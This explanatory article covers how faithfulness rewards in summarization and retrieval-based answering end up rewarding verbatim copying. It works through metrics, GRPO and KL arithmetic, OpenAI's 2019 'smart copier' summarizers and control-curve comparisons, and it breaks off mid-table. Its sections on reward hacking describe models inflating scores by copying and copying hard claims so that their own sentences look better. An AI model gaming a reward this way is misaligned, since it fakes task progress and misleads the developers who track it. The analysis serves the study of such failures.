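# When rewarding faithfulness to inputs also rewards copying

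## How a reward for faithfulness can be raised by copying

In generative AI research, faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied material supports a model's output. The material may be a news article to summarize, passages retrieved to answer a question, a photograph to edit or code to repair. Developers score models on faithfulness because models often add details that their sources lack, and some developers now use the same scores as rewards in training. But an exact copy of the material agrees with it almost perfectly, so a model can raise its score by copying more without doing the intended work any better.

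An invented news item shows how this happens:

> The council closed the Mill Lane footbridge on Tuesday after an inspection found corrosion in two supports. Engineers expect repairs to take six weeks. Until then, pedestrians can cross at Station Road, 400 meters to the north.

One possible summary is the first sentence, copied whole. Another is written afresh:

> Corroded supports have shut the Mill Lane footbridge for about six weeks; walkers can detour by Station Road.

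Most readers would choose the second. It is one word longer than the copied sentence and adds the length of the closure and the other route. Yet a checker, a model that estimates whether a text supports a given sentence, tends to score the copied sentence higher because the article contains that exact sentence. To score the rewritten one, the checker has to match "shut" with "closed" and connect the six weeks of repairs to the closure. Both steps are sound, but each can lower the estimate. Suppose the checker returns 0.99 for the copy and 0.90 for the rewrite. Developers often turn such estimates into a yes or no. Vectara, a company that ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material, counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. Both bridge summaries would pass, but over thousands of articles, more rewritten summaries than copied ones would score below 0.5.

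Some rewritten summaries deserve a lower faithfulness score, because rewriting can introduce real mistakes. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) give an example in *FEQA*. The source was a story about the death of the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898. A summarizer merged two of its sentences into "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." Durmus and colleagues considered straight copies so likely to be faithful that they left them out of their human check.

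The checkers also contribute to the higher reward for copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, point out that models of this kind tend to accept a sentence that shares many words with the text, and a copied sentence shares all of them. Their checkers accepted a model's own sentences more often the closer those sentences were to the nearest source sentence. That pattern alone cannot distinguish bias from accurate scoring, since looser rewrites may also be wrong more often. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), both automatic factuality scores similarly favored summaries worded like the original, in a set of 120 generated summaries of research papers, 22 of which contained hallucinated content. The researchers decided not to select summaries by those scores.

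### Faithfulness and truth

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if any span of it lacks support in the input document, even if the span is true. Summaries may paraphrase the document and include anything a reader can infer from it. One of their examples is an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's summary and a model's summary both mention the year 2016, which is correct but unfaithful because the article does not contain it. A summary that repeats a wrong date from an article is faithful but false, because copying a sentence also copies any errors in it.

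*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses "hallucination" both for output that contradicts the user's prompt and for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, so the word alone doesn't show which is meant.

Researchers disagree about whether to penalize a model for adding true information that is not in the input. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they improve the summary, although they also found that over 90% of what summarizers of the time added from outside the article was wrong. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), on hospital discharge summaries, takes the stricter view that unsupported information harms transparency even when it is correct. The stricter standard is also more practical, because a checker needs only the input, whereas checking truth in general requires knowledge of the world. Vectara argues that a general truth checker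 would have to solve the hallucination problem itself, and would presumably need to be at least as large as the models being tested.

Even under the strict standard, some sentences are hard to classify. An article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus mentions his sixth green jacket, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Anyone who follows golf will accept that, but a careful reader who doesn't may object. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) call a sentence "Out-Dependent" if it follows from the document only with the help of outside knowledge. Of the 2,044 summary sentences they annotated, about 9% on average across models were Out-Dependent. For comparison, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations. A single sentence can contain both an inference from outside knowledge and a hallucination. Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting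 Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes a short police report about plants in a "grow house", which Google's PaLM model summarized as a find of cannabis worth an estimated £100,000. Cannabis is a reasonable inference for anyone who knows the term "grow house", but nothing in the report supports the £100,000 figure.

How a checker treats these doubtful cases affects how much it rewards copying. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that judges single summary sentences. The instructions permit stylistic paraphrase but add, "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful." This caution suits a hospital or a law office, but it also makes copying safer than paraphrasing, because each changed word adds a small risk that the judge will label the sentence unfaithful.

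### Input, target and training data

In the bridge example, the article is the input, the text the model receives when it answers. The newspaper's editor may also have written a summary, which the scorer compares with the model's. That summary is a target, and the model does not receive it. The training data are the texts the model learned from earlier, perhaps including older stories about the same bridge. An output can duplicate any of these, but the duplication happens differently in each case.

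Copying from the input is the easiest way to raise a faithfulness reward, since the words are already in the prompt. The reward can encourage copying directly because it compares the output with the input.

Comparing the output with a target works differently, because the model isn't given the target and so can't copy it directly. ROUGE, a long-standing score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a generated summary shares with one written by a person. A model can come close to the target by doing the task well, because the target was in its training data, or because the target and input share much of their text. The last case is common. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) found that the human summaries in a widely used collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles lean strongly toward lifting passages from the article (the extractive style) over putting its content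 in new words (the abstractive style). With such targets, copying from the article also tends to bring the output closer to the target. Code repair is similar, because a corrected program usually keeps most lines of the faulty one.

A model can recite training data that does not appear in its input. For example, a model asked for the opening of a famous novel may produce it word for word. Researchers use the term "memorization" for the ability to reproduce particular training data exactly or almost exactly. A reward for output that the input supports credits a recited sentence only if the input happens to support it too. When a well-known passage appears in both the prompt and the training data, a reader cannot tell from the output alone which one it came from.

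### Copy coverage and copy density

Grusky and colleagues devised two measures of copying from the input to compare the house styles of 38 news publishers. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) later applied these measures to answers written from passages, calling them copy coverage and copy density.

Both start from a list of copied fragments. A program reads the output from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run of words, starting there, that also occurs in the input. It records that run as a fragment and continues after it; a word without any match counts as new. Write |f| for the number of words in a fragment and |S| for the number of words in the whole output. Then:

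coverage = (sum of |f| over all fragments) / |S|

density = (sum of |f|² over all fragments) / |S|

Coverage is the share of the output's words that lie inside copied fragments. Density is the average, over the output's words, of the length of the fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. Each fragment therefore adds the square of its length to the total, which gives long fragments more weight. Take a ten-word answer with one copied fragment of six words and another of two. Its coverage is (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8 and its density is (36 + 4)/10 = 4.0. If the eight copied words were instead separate one-word fragments, coverage would still be 0.8, but density would fall to 0.8.

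| Output | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten words, two longer fragments | 6, 2 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Ten words, scattered matches | 1 (eight times) | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Bridge summary, copied | 17 | 1.00 | 17.0 |
| Bridge summary, written afresh | 1, 4, 2, 1, 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898" | 6, 4 | 1.00 | 5.2 |

The fresh bridge summary has a coverage above one half, although its longest copied run is only "the Mill Lane footbridge." Names, numbers and common words raise coverage in any accurate summary, so coverage alone is weak evidence of copying. Density is hard to compare across outputs of different lengths, because a verbatim copy has a density equal to its length and a long quotation therefore scores higher than a short one.

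The last row shows that neither number measures faithfulness. Every word of its sentence comes from a fragment of the source, yet the sentence is false. Grusky and colleagues made the same point about coverage, noting that words taken from an article can be rearranged to convey ideas that the article does not contain.

Pham and colleagues needed to classify each sentence, so they used a stricter count. It includes only copied runs of at least five words, and a sentence is labeled copied if these runs make up at least half of its words. Any other sentence is labeled authored, meaning the model wrote it itself. By this rule, the ten-word answer with fragments of six and two words is copied (0.6), while the answer with scattered matches (0) and the fresh bridge summary are authored. The false sentence about the oldest person also counts as copied, which is one reason to say copied sentences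 are almost always supported, not always.

### From a score to a reward

Vectara acknowledges in the FAQ for its *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) that a summarizer that just copied and pasted would score 100%. Its defense is that the leaderboard measures only factual consistency, that a model that only copied would do badly at other tasks, and that none of the ranked models had trained on its checker's output. It advises against using the score alone. A newer version of the test limits summaries to 20% of the passage's length. This prevents a model from copying the whole passage, but it can still copy a sentence.

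The defense is reasonable for ranking models that developers built for other purposes, but it no longer holds once a developer trains a model to raise the score.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer samples several answers to the same prompt, computes a reward for each, and adjusts the model to make the tokens of high-reward answers more probable. A common faithfulness reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the checker finds supported. If copied sentences turn up more often in the high-reward answers, training makes copying more likely, even without an instruction to copy.

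GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version of this procedure, compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability. Pham and colleagues give an example with two answers of three sentences each. All three sentences of the first answer are supported, one of them because it is copied, so the answer's reward is 1. The second answer has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is 2/3. The average is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Because every token in an answer receives the same advantage, training makes the copied sentence more probable and makes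 all three sentences of the second answer less probable, including the two supported ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without using a reward during training. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. If the developer ranks the answers in each pair by a faithfulness score, the one that copies more will often be labeled better, so the training data will favor copying.

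Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises a reward without producing what the reward was meant to encourage. The term does not imply that the model intends this. Whether copying counts as reward hacking depends on the task, since more copying is an improvement when a user wants exact quotations.

### The reward as a function of copying

Simple arithmetic shows how much copying is worth. Let an answer have n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker supports and s_a the share of the authored ones. The reward is the number of supported sentences divided by n:

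R = (n_c · s_c + n_a · s_a) / n

Write p for the share of copied sentences, n_c/n. The authored share is then 1 − p, and

R = p · s_c + (1 − p) · s_a = s_a + p(s_c − s_a)

With the two support rates fixed, this is linear in p. It increases with p whenever the checker marks copied sentences as supported more often than authored ones. Pham and colleagues found that difference for every model and question set they examined.

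Suppose the rates are 0.98 for copied sentences and 0.90 for authored ones (both invented). When the share of copied sentences, p, is 0.4, the reward is 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.932. When p is 0.7, it is 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.956. The reward rises by 0.024 even though the authored sentences have not improved.

To gain the same 0.024 with copying held at 0.4, the model would have to raise s_a, the support rate of its own sentences, from 0.90 to 0.94. It would have to eliminate two in every five of its errors, which is probably much harder than quoting more. Copying also weakens the incentive to improve. The reward multiplies s_a by 1 − p, so a gain in s_a adds 60% of its size to the reward at p = 0.4 but only 30% at p = 0.7. Copying can even hide a decline. If p rises from 0.4 to 0.7, s_a can fall from 0.90 to 0.82 and the reward will still be 0.932, where it started.

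The formula is true by definition for any answer that contains both kinds of sentence. The claim that copying raises the reward also assumes that s_c and s_a stay constant as p changes, and in real training they may not. A model might learn to copy the difficult claims, such as dates and figures, and write only the easy ones itself. Its authored support rate, s_a, would then rise even though the model had become no better at putting difficult claims into its own words. A developer who tracks only s_a could mistake this for progress.

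A KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty is the usual safeguard against training that makes a model worse. It penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities, with a strength set by a coefficient β. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers start out equally probable and earn rewards of 0.932 and 0.956, then at β = 0.04, the value Pham and colleagues used, the second becomes about 1.8 times as probable as the first (exp(0.024/0.04)). At β = 0.4, the ratio is only 1.06. A stronger penalty reduces the pull toward copying, but it equally reduces the pull toward an answer that earned the same extra reward through better writing.

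## A 2019 summarizer trained on human preferences that copied whole sentences

Human judges can also reward copying. OpenAI found this when it trained language models to write summaries that people preferred. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) called the resulting models "smart copiers" because they mostly copied whole sentences from the input but varied which ones.

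The researchers started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. It summarized texts from two collections. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with highlights from the news sites, and TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") pairs Reddit posts with short summaries by the posters. No formula captures what makes a summary good, so the researchers hired people through the data-labeling company Scale AI to choose between summaries.

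A labeler read a text and picked the best of four summaries. Each main model used about 60,000 such choices. From them the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which gives each summary a score r. It predicts that the labeler will pick summary b with probability

P(b) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r_0) + exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3))

If one summary scores 1 and the other three score 0, the predicted chance of the first being chosen is 48%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model receives only the choices, not the reasons for them, so its scores change in the same way whether labelers chose a summary because it was accurate or because it looked copied.

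GPT-2 then wrote about two million summaries in reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = r − β · log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the summary, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives it. The second term is the KL penalty, with β set to 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. When the researchers left it out of a related experiment on writing cheerful text, the model produced strings of repeated words. This kind of penalty works well against gibberish but less well against copying, because copied sentences are ordinary English and the original model already copied some.

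### How much the models copied, and how accurate they were

The summarizer copied 71% of the sentences in its TL;DR summaries whole from the input, and 98% of those in its CNN/Daily Mail summaries, although the researchers had built in no copying mechanism. Another version started from a GPT-2 that had first learned to imitate the human-written summaries (supervised training). After the same kind of human feedback, it copied only 6% and 30%. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports the share of new sentences for every version, converted here to the share copied. The researchers also checked 30 summaries per collection for statements that the input did not support.

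| Model | Copied sentences, TL;DR | Copied sentences, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries | 1% | 3% | not checked | not checked |

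The models that copied most were by far the most accurate, at about 90% and 95% as rounded in the paper. These percentages are rough because the samples were only 30, but a gap between 26 and 11 out of 30 is hard to attribute to chance. The other models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together. For example, one article reported that bad weather had kept a solar-powered plane in China for two and a half weeks. The original GPT-2 wrote "two weeks", while the model trained only on human feedback copied the sentence with the right figure.

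It is less clear why the starting point mattered so much. Before any human feedback, the supervised model copied twice as many news sentences as the original GPT-2, yet after the feedback training it copied far fewer, so the initial rate of copying cannot be the reason. Perhaps imitation had established a summary-writing style firmly enough that the later training left it mostly intact. Ziegler and colleagues did not test this.

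Comparing the models' outputs with human-written summaries would have ranked the models differently. On news, the supervised model with human feedback had an average ROUGE score, which measures shared wording with those summaries, of 31.6, and the heavy copier had 28.7. But labelers chose the heavy copier over that model for 74% of news articles and 80% of Reddit posts.

### Why the labelers chose copies

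Three labelers compared the summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided. The heavy copier beat the human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. It lost to lead-3, a rule that copies the first three sentences and needs no training, winning on only 45% of Reddit posts and 40% of news articles.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The simpler one is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Under the written instructions, a summary was bad if it added information that wasn't in the text, and a news summary was also bad if it included quotations that weren't verbatim. The instructions did not penalize copying. When the original GPT-2 happened to copy, the result was accurate, so labelers picked it, and training made copying more frequent.

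That does not explain why labelers passed over the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation is that some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. A labeler can find a copied sentence in an article within seconds but has to read the article to check a paraphrase. OpenAI described the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it." Labelers rated summaries while the model trained, answering about half an hour after each request, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended.

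Nobody watched the labelers work, so the shortcut is an inference from their choices. Agreement rates are loosely consistent with it. In a sample of TL;DR comparisons, each person picked the best of four summaries, so random picks would match 25% of the time. Two labelers matched 46% of the time, two researchers 61%, and a labeler and a researcher 38%. The labelers seem to have shared a standard slightly different from the researchers'. However, the summaries in the sample came from the original GPT-2, before training had made copying common.

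Labelers also had good reason to reject some of the human-written summaries. One Reddit user summed up a long, heartfelt post about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 study, examined news summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their more carefully trained labelers also rated lead-3 above the CNN/Daily Mail highlights, at 6.23 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Length explained part of the gap, but they estimated that lead-3 would still score slightly higher at equal length, at 5.68. They read 20 cases in which a labeler had strongly preferred lead-3. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because the editors had written for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10 the highlights contained information that was not in the article. Stiennon and colleagues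 concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

So the labelers' preference for copied sentences on news articles can be explained without assuming they took a shortcut. On Reddit posts, however, the 2019 labelers chose lead-3 over the human-written summaries 97% of the time, while the 2020 labelers rated simple copying rules poorly. Lead-3 is a fixed rule, so a change in the model can't explain the reversal. Better labeling probably explains some of it, but the 2020 team also removed the shortest human-written summaries, and the one about Emma would have been too short to keep.

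### Had the reward model learned more than copying?

Choosing the right sentences to copy is part of a summarizer's job. Ziegler and colleagues looked for signs of this in texts with uninformative openings, such as Reddit posts that begin with "hi" or "okay" and news articles with a colon in the first three words. The model that copied heavily started its summary with the article's first three words for 77.6% of all news articles, but for only 1.4% of those with uninformative openings. On Reddit, the rate was 28.3% for all posts and 0.2% for those with uninformative openings.

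The original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so skipping them may not reflect judgment. It copied the first three words of 10.4% of all news articles but only 1.0% of those with a colon. If the reward model gave every copied summary the same bonus and ignored everything else, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that training would multiply the probability of every copied summary by the same factor. Copies that open with "hi" would stay as rare, relative to other copies, as they were before training. A reward for copying alone could therefore produce a model that skips greetings, and Ziegler and colleagues accept that they cannot show their reward model did more than reward copying. Also, only 297 news articles had such an opening, so 1.0% and 1.4% are about three and four articles.

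On news, the model's summaries and those from lead-3, which takes an article's first three sentences, both consisted almost entirely of copied sentences, so labelers were mainly comparing which sentences each had taken. They preferred lead-3 60% of the time. The model's selection did not beat this fixed rule, though the rule is a strong one for news, where the main facts usually come first.

A more direct test is to give the reward model pairs of summaries and see which it scores higher. Stiennon and colleagues did this with their 2020 reward models. The larger one scored the human-written summary above the post's first three sentences in 56% of cases and above three random sentences in 60%, which a model that rewarded only copying would almost never do. It also scored the first three sentences higher in their original order than shuffled (76%), and a correct summary higher than one with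 the people's roles reversed (97%). Although 56% is a thin margin, these reward models had clearly learned to reward more than copying. The same may not be true of the 2019 reward model, which learned from different labelers.

### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues dropped the continuous labeling. They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained between them, which left time to check the labelers' work. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to hurry. Labelers went through paid training, got feedback on their choices and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. On a subset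 of comparisons between two summaries, where random picks would agree half the time, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The team also used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Training always began from a supervised model, and the KL penalty kept the trained model close to it. They trained only on Reddit posts, partly because copying rules do so well on CNN/Daily Mail. They asked labelers to weigh qualities including accuracy, clarity and concision, but still not copying.

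The measure of copying was the share of adjacent word pairs in a summary that also appear, in the same order, in the post. With human feedback, this share fell from 48.9% to 46.0% for the larger model and rose from 49.0% to 53.3% for the smaller one. It moved in the same directions when the models summarized news. Human feedback thus no longer produced a summarizer that did little but copy, but it did not reliably reduce copying either. These percentages are not comparable with the 71% and 98% from 2019, which count whole sentences.

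They also don't show which change helped. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) asked whether anyone had tested the claim that labeling in batches works better than labeling continuously, and another wanted a direct comparison with the 2019 system. The 2019 figures suggest that the starting point accounts for much of the improvement. Starting from a supervised model reduced whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts to 6%, even with the old labeling.

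Better labeling did not remove every bias. The 2020 labelers liked longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length. Adjusting for length lowered the larger model's win rate against human-written summaries from 70% to 65%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how, more generally, raters who are tired or find a text hard to assess may fall back on a rule such as "longer is better", which training then exploits.

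A mild preference for copied wording may not be a mistake. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their smaller supervised model, labelers preferred the one with more copying 58% of the time, and the researchers preferred it 62% of the time. For summaries from the larger model trained on human feedback, labelers preferred it 53% of the time. A plausible explanation is that copying is a useful sign of accuracy when a model paraphrases badly, and matters less as its paraphrases improve.

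People also seem to accept more copying in the summaries they rate than they do in the summaries they write. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), freelance writers and Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, each summarized articles in about 50 words. The model's summaries had a copy density of 12.1 and the writers' 2.07, although nobody had asked the writers to avoid copying. Annotators who did not know which was which liked the two equally well overall. One annotator, whose own summaries for the study had a density of 2.5, still preferred the model's in 57% of pairs. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that language models still keep closer to the source's wording than human authors do when summarizing scientific papers. The 2023 paper raises the possibility that training on ratings exploits the difference between how people write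 and how they judge, but does not test it.

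## Summarization scores that rise with copying, and comparisons at equal copying

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers score most summaries automatically. A copied summary's score depends on what the metric compares it with.

### What a copied summary earns

ROUGE measures how much a summary overlaps with a target. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision (the matched share of the summary) and recall (the matched share of the target).

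Suppose the target for the bridge story is the fresh summary that begins "Corroded supports have shut". Copying the article's 17-word first sentence gives a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.29, because it shares five words with the 18-word target. Copying the entire article raises the shared words to ten and F1 to 0.36, even though the copy is twice as long as the target. If the editor had used the article's first sentence as the target, copying that sentence would score a perfect 1.

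FEQA, proposed by Durmus and colleagues, needs no target. A program picks out the names and noun phrases in a summary sentence and treats each as an answer. One model writes a question for each answer, and another looks for the answer to that question in the article. The score is the average F1 between the words of the two answers. A copied sentence scores very high because the article contains every answer in the same words. For the fresh bridge summary, one question might be "What has shut the Mill Lane footbridge?" The summary's answer is "corroded supports" and the article's is "corrosion in two supports". They mean the same thing but share only one word, so F1 is 0.33. Durmus and colleagues manually checked 100 question-answer pairs and put the share of correct answers penalized for different wording at 16%.

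An entailment checker estimates the probability that the article implies the summary. A sentence copied from the article scores close to 100%, but a false sentence can also score well if it shares enough words with the article. For example, one article described hospital staff in Wrexham under "considerable pressure" while ambulances waited outside. The checker that Durmus and colleagues tested gave a 73% probability to a summary claiming that inspectors had rated a ward there "inadequate".

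They compared these scores with human judgments on CNN/Daily Mail and on XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose opening sentences are removed and used as the target summaries. FEQA and ROUGE-1 were both less reliable on XSum, where the summaries used more new wording. FEQA's correlation with the human judgments was 0.32 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.26 on XSum. ROUGE-1, computed here against the article's own sentences, had a correlation of 0.12 on CNN/Daily Mail and about zero on XSum. The entailment checker's correlation was near zero on both.

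### More rewriting, more errors

In the same human judgments, errors increased with rewriting. Durmus and colleagues measured rewriting as the share of three-word sequences in a summary sentence that do not appear in the article, again leaving out straight copies. One of their summarizers was a pointer-generator, a 2017 design that can copy words directly from the input. When it was trained on CNN/Daily Mail, 13% of its sequences were new, and annotators judged 70% of its sentences faithful. When it was trained on XSum, 97% of its sequences were new, and annotators judged only 40% of its sentences faithful.

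Those two cases differ in more than rewriting. An XSum target often contains facts that appeared only in the removed opening sentence, so a model trained on such targets learns to add facts that the article lacks. Faithfulness also depends on the summarizer. On CNN/Daily Mail, 39% of the sequences written by BERTSUM, which builds on a pretrained language model, were new, three times the pointer-generator's share, yet 95% of its sentences were faithful. To test whether a method makes a summarizer more accurate, researchers need to compare the result with a summarizer that copies equally often.

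### A control curve for copying

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) built such a comparison in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They sorted the training examples into four equal groups by the copy coverage of their targets, and trained BART, a pretrained text-generation model, separately on each group. These control models use no method for improving faithfulness and differ mainly in how much their training targets copy. Three annotators judged each model's summaries of 200 articles.

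On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, the four models had coverages of 50%, 61%, 74% and 87%, and faithfulness scores of 72%, 80%, 87% and 89%. The curve through these points shows how faithful a plain model is at each level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues define a system's effective faithfulness as how far its faithfulness score is above the curve at the same coverage.

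They tested two published methods for improving faithfulness. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly, because many of them have unsupported targets. The other method trains only on the words of each target that a checker called DAE (dependency arc entailment) labels factual. The last two columns below are linearly interpolated between the four control points.

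| System on Gigaword | Coverage | Faithful | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data (baseline) | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |
| Selector with a stricter threshold | 68.4% | 86.0% | 83.8% | +2.2 |

Both published methods improved on the baseline by at least three points, but neither scored above the curve. On WikiHow, a collection of how-to instructions, DAE training scored above the curve, but Loss Truncation again did not. Ladhak and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from extra copying.

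The Gigaword results support a weaker conclusion. Loss Truncation gained 3.8 points over the baseline, but the curve rises by only about 0.6 points between their two levels of coverage. Most of the gain came from moving a model that was well below the curve almost up to it, so extra copying explains little of the improvement. The method still did no better than plain BART trained on a quarter of the data. It is unclear why the baseline did so badly, but targets with a consistent amount of copying may be easier to learn from.

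The selector that Ladhak and colleagues designed runs all four control models on an article and picks the summary with the least copying among those that pass a checker. They fine-tuned the checker on their human judgments and chose the threshold for passing. On Gigaword, the selector copied much less than the baseline and was slightly more faithful. It was above the curve on both collections, and that agreement matters because differences of two or three points are small for a sample of 200 articles.

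Better checking could greatly improve the selector. When the researchers used the human judgments to choose among the four summaries, faithfulness on Gigaword reached 98% at a coverage of only 64%, so at least one of the four models had written a faithful summary for nearly every article.

### The same model at several levels of copying

Training four extra models is expensive, and it works only if the training targets vary in how much they copy. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, instead changed how a finished model chooses its words. While the model writes, their method multiplies the probability of a candidate summary by a discount for each copied fragment:

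discount = 2^(−|f|² / h²)

Here |f| is the fragment's length in words, and h sets the strength of the discount. At h = 4, a four-word fragment halves the summary's probability, and an eight-word fragment divides it by 16. Two separate four-word fragments divide it only by four, so the discount discourages long copied runs more than it discourages use of the article's vocabulary. Inverting the discount rewards copying.

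With four BART models and several settings for each, they produced 17 sets of 600 summaries, or 10,200 in total. Annotators judged one randomly chosen sentence from each summary. The researchers measured rewriting, A, by first calculating the shares of the summary's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the article. A fifth number is the longest series of words found in the same order in both texts, divided by the summary's length. A is one minus the harmonic mean of these five numbers. They combined A with F, the percentage of judged sentences that were faithful:

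adjusted score = (2F + A) / 3

The results for the model trained on CNN/Daily Mail were as follows.

| Setting | Rewriting (A) | Faithful (F) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying, h = 2 | 9.7 | 94.8 | 66.5 |
| No constraint | 17.6 | 91.2 | 66.7 |
| Penalty for copying, h = 4 | 43.5 | 87.0 | 72.5 |
| Penalty for copying, h = 2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 74.7 |

Faithfulness fell as rewriting increased, this time with the same model and training data. The milder penalty cut copy density from 15.4 to 4.6 but barely changed ROUGE-L, which went from 41.0 to 41.5 on the full test set. A developer tracking only ROUGE would hardly have noticed the change in copying.

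To compare models at equal copying, Dreyer and colleagues fitted a line to each model's results and used it to estimate faithfulness at A = 50. The CNN/Daily Mail model reached 84.4% and the XSum model 56.7%. The XSum figure is a slight extrapolation, since that model's A never fell below 55.8, even with a strong reward for copying. The gap is still far too large for copying to explain, and probably reflects the unsupported facts in XSum's targets.

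The adjusted score can reverse a ranking. On CNN/Daily Mail, annotators judged 92.5% of the pointer-generator's sentences faithful and 91.2% of BART's, so by faithfulness alone the pointer-generator wins. But its A was only 5.5, against 16.8 for BART:

pointer-generator: (2 × 92.5 + 5.5) / 3 = 63.5

BART: (2 × 91.2 + 16.8) / 3 = 66.4

The double weight on faithfulness is a convention, but BART stays ahead unless faithfulness counts for almost nine times as much as rewriting.

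The 2020 judgments by Durmus and colleagues help explain the pointer-generator's high score. About 70% of its CNN/Daily Mail sentences were copies or substrings of article sentences, and 70% of the rest were faithful. If every copied sentence was faithful, the total would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.91, close to the 92.5% that Dreyer and colleagues measured. BERTSUM copied far less, and 95% of the sentences it didn't copy were faithful, yet its overall score was lower, at 90.0%. The two teams used different annotators, so the match is only approximate, but the pointer-generator seems to have scored well because it copied so much, despite a high error rate in the sentences it composed itself.

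The adjusted score would make a poor training reward. When the CNN/Daily Mail model moved from the unconstrained setting to the strong penalty, its share of unfaithful sentences rose from 8.8% to 23.3%, but its adjusted score still rose by eight points. Under the formula, two extra points of rewriting make up for one lost point of faithfulness, so a model could raise this reward by rewording more text, even if it got some of it wrong. Comparing systems at a fixed level of rewriting avoids this problem.

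### Training on an entailment reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarizers directly on an entailment checker's estimates. They were aware that such a reward could produce summaries that copied more or conveyed less. They started from T5, a pretrained text-generation model with 11 billion parameters in its largest version, and first trained it in the ordinary way on XSum. Reinforcement learning then maximized

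R = (1 − α) · log P − α · log(π / ρ)

where P is the checker's estimate that the article supports the summary. The second term is the KL penalty, with π for the model in training and ρ for the starting model, as before. One version used α = 0.1 and another used α = 0.2, a stronger penalty, along with less random sampling.

| XSum result, 11-billion-parameter model | Before reinforcement learning | Weaker KL penalty | Stronger KL penalty |
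|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the checker | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Supported, according to human raters | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
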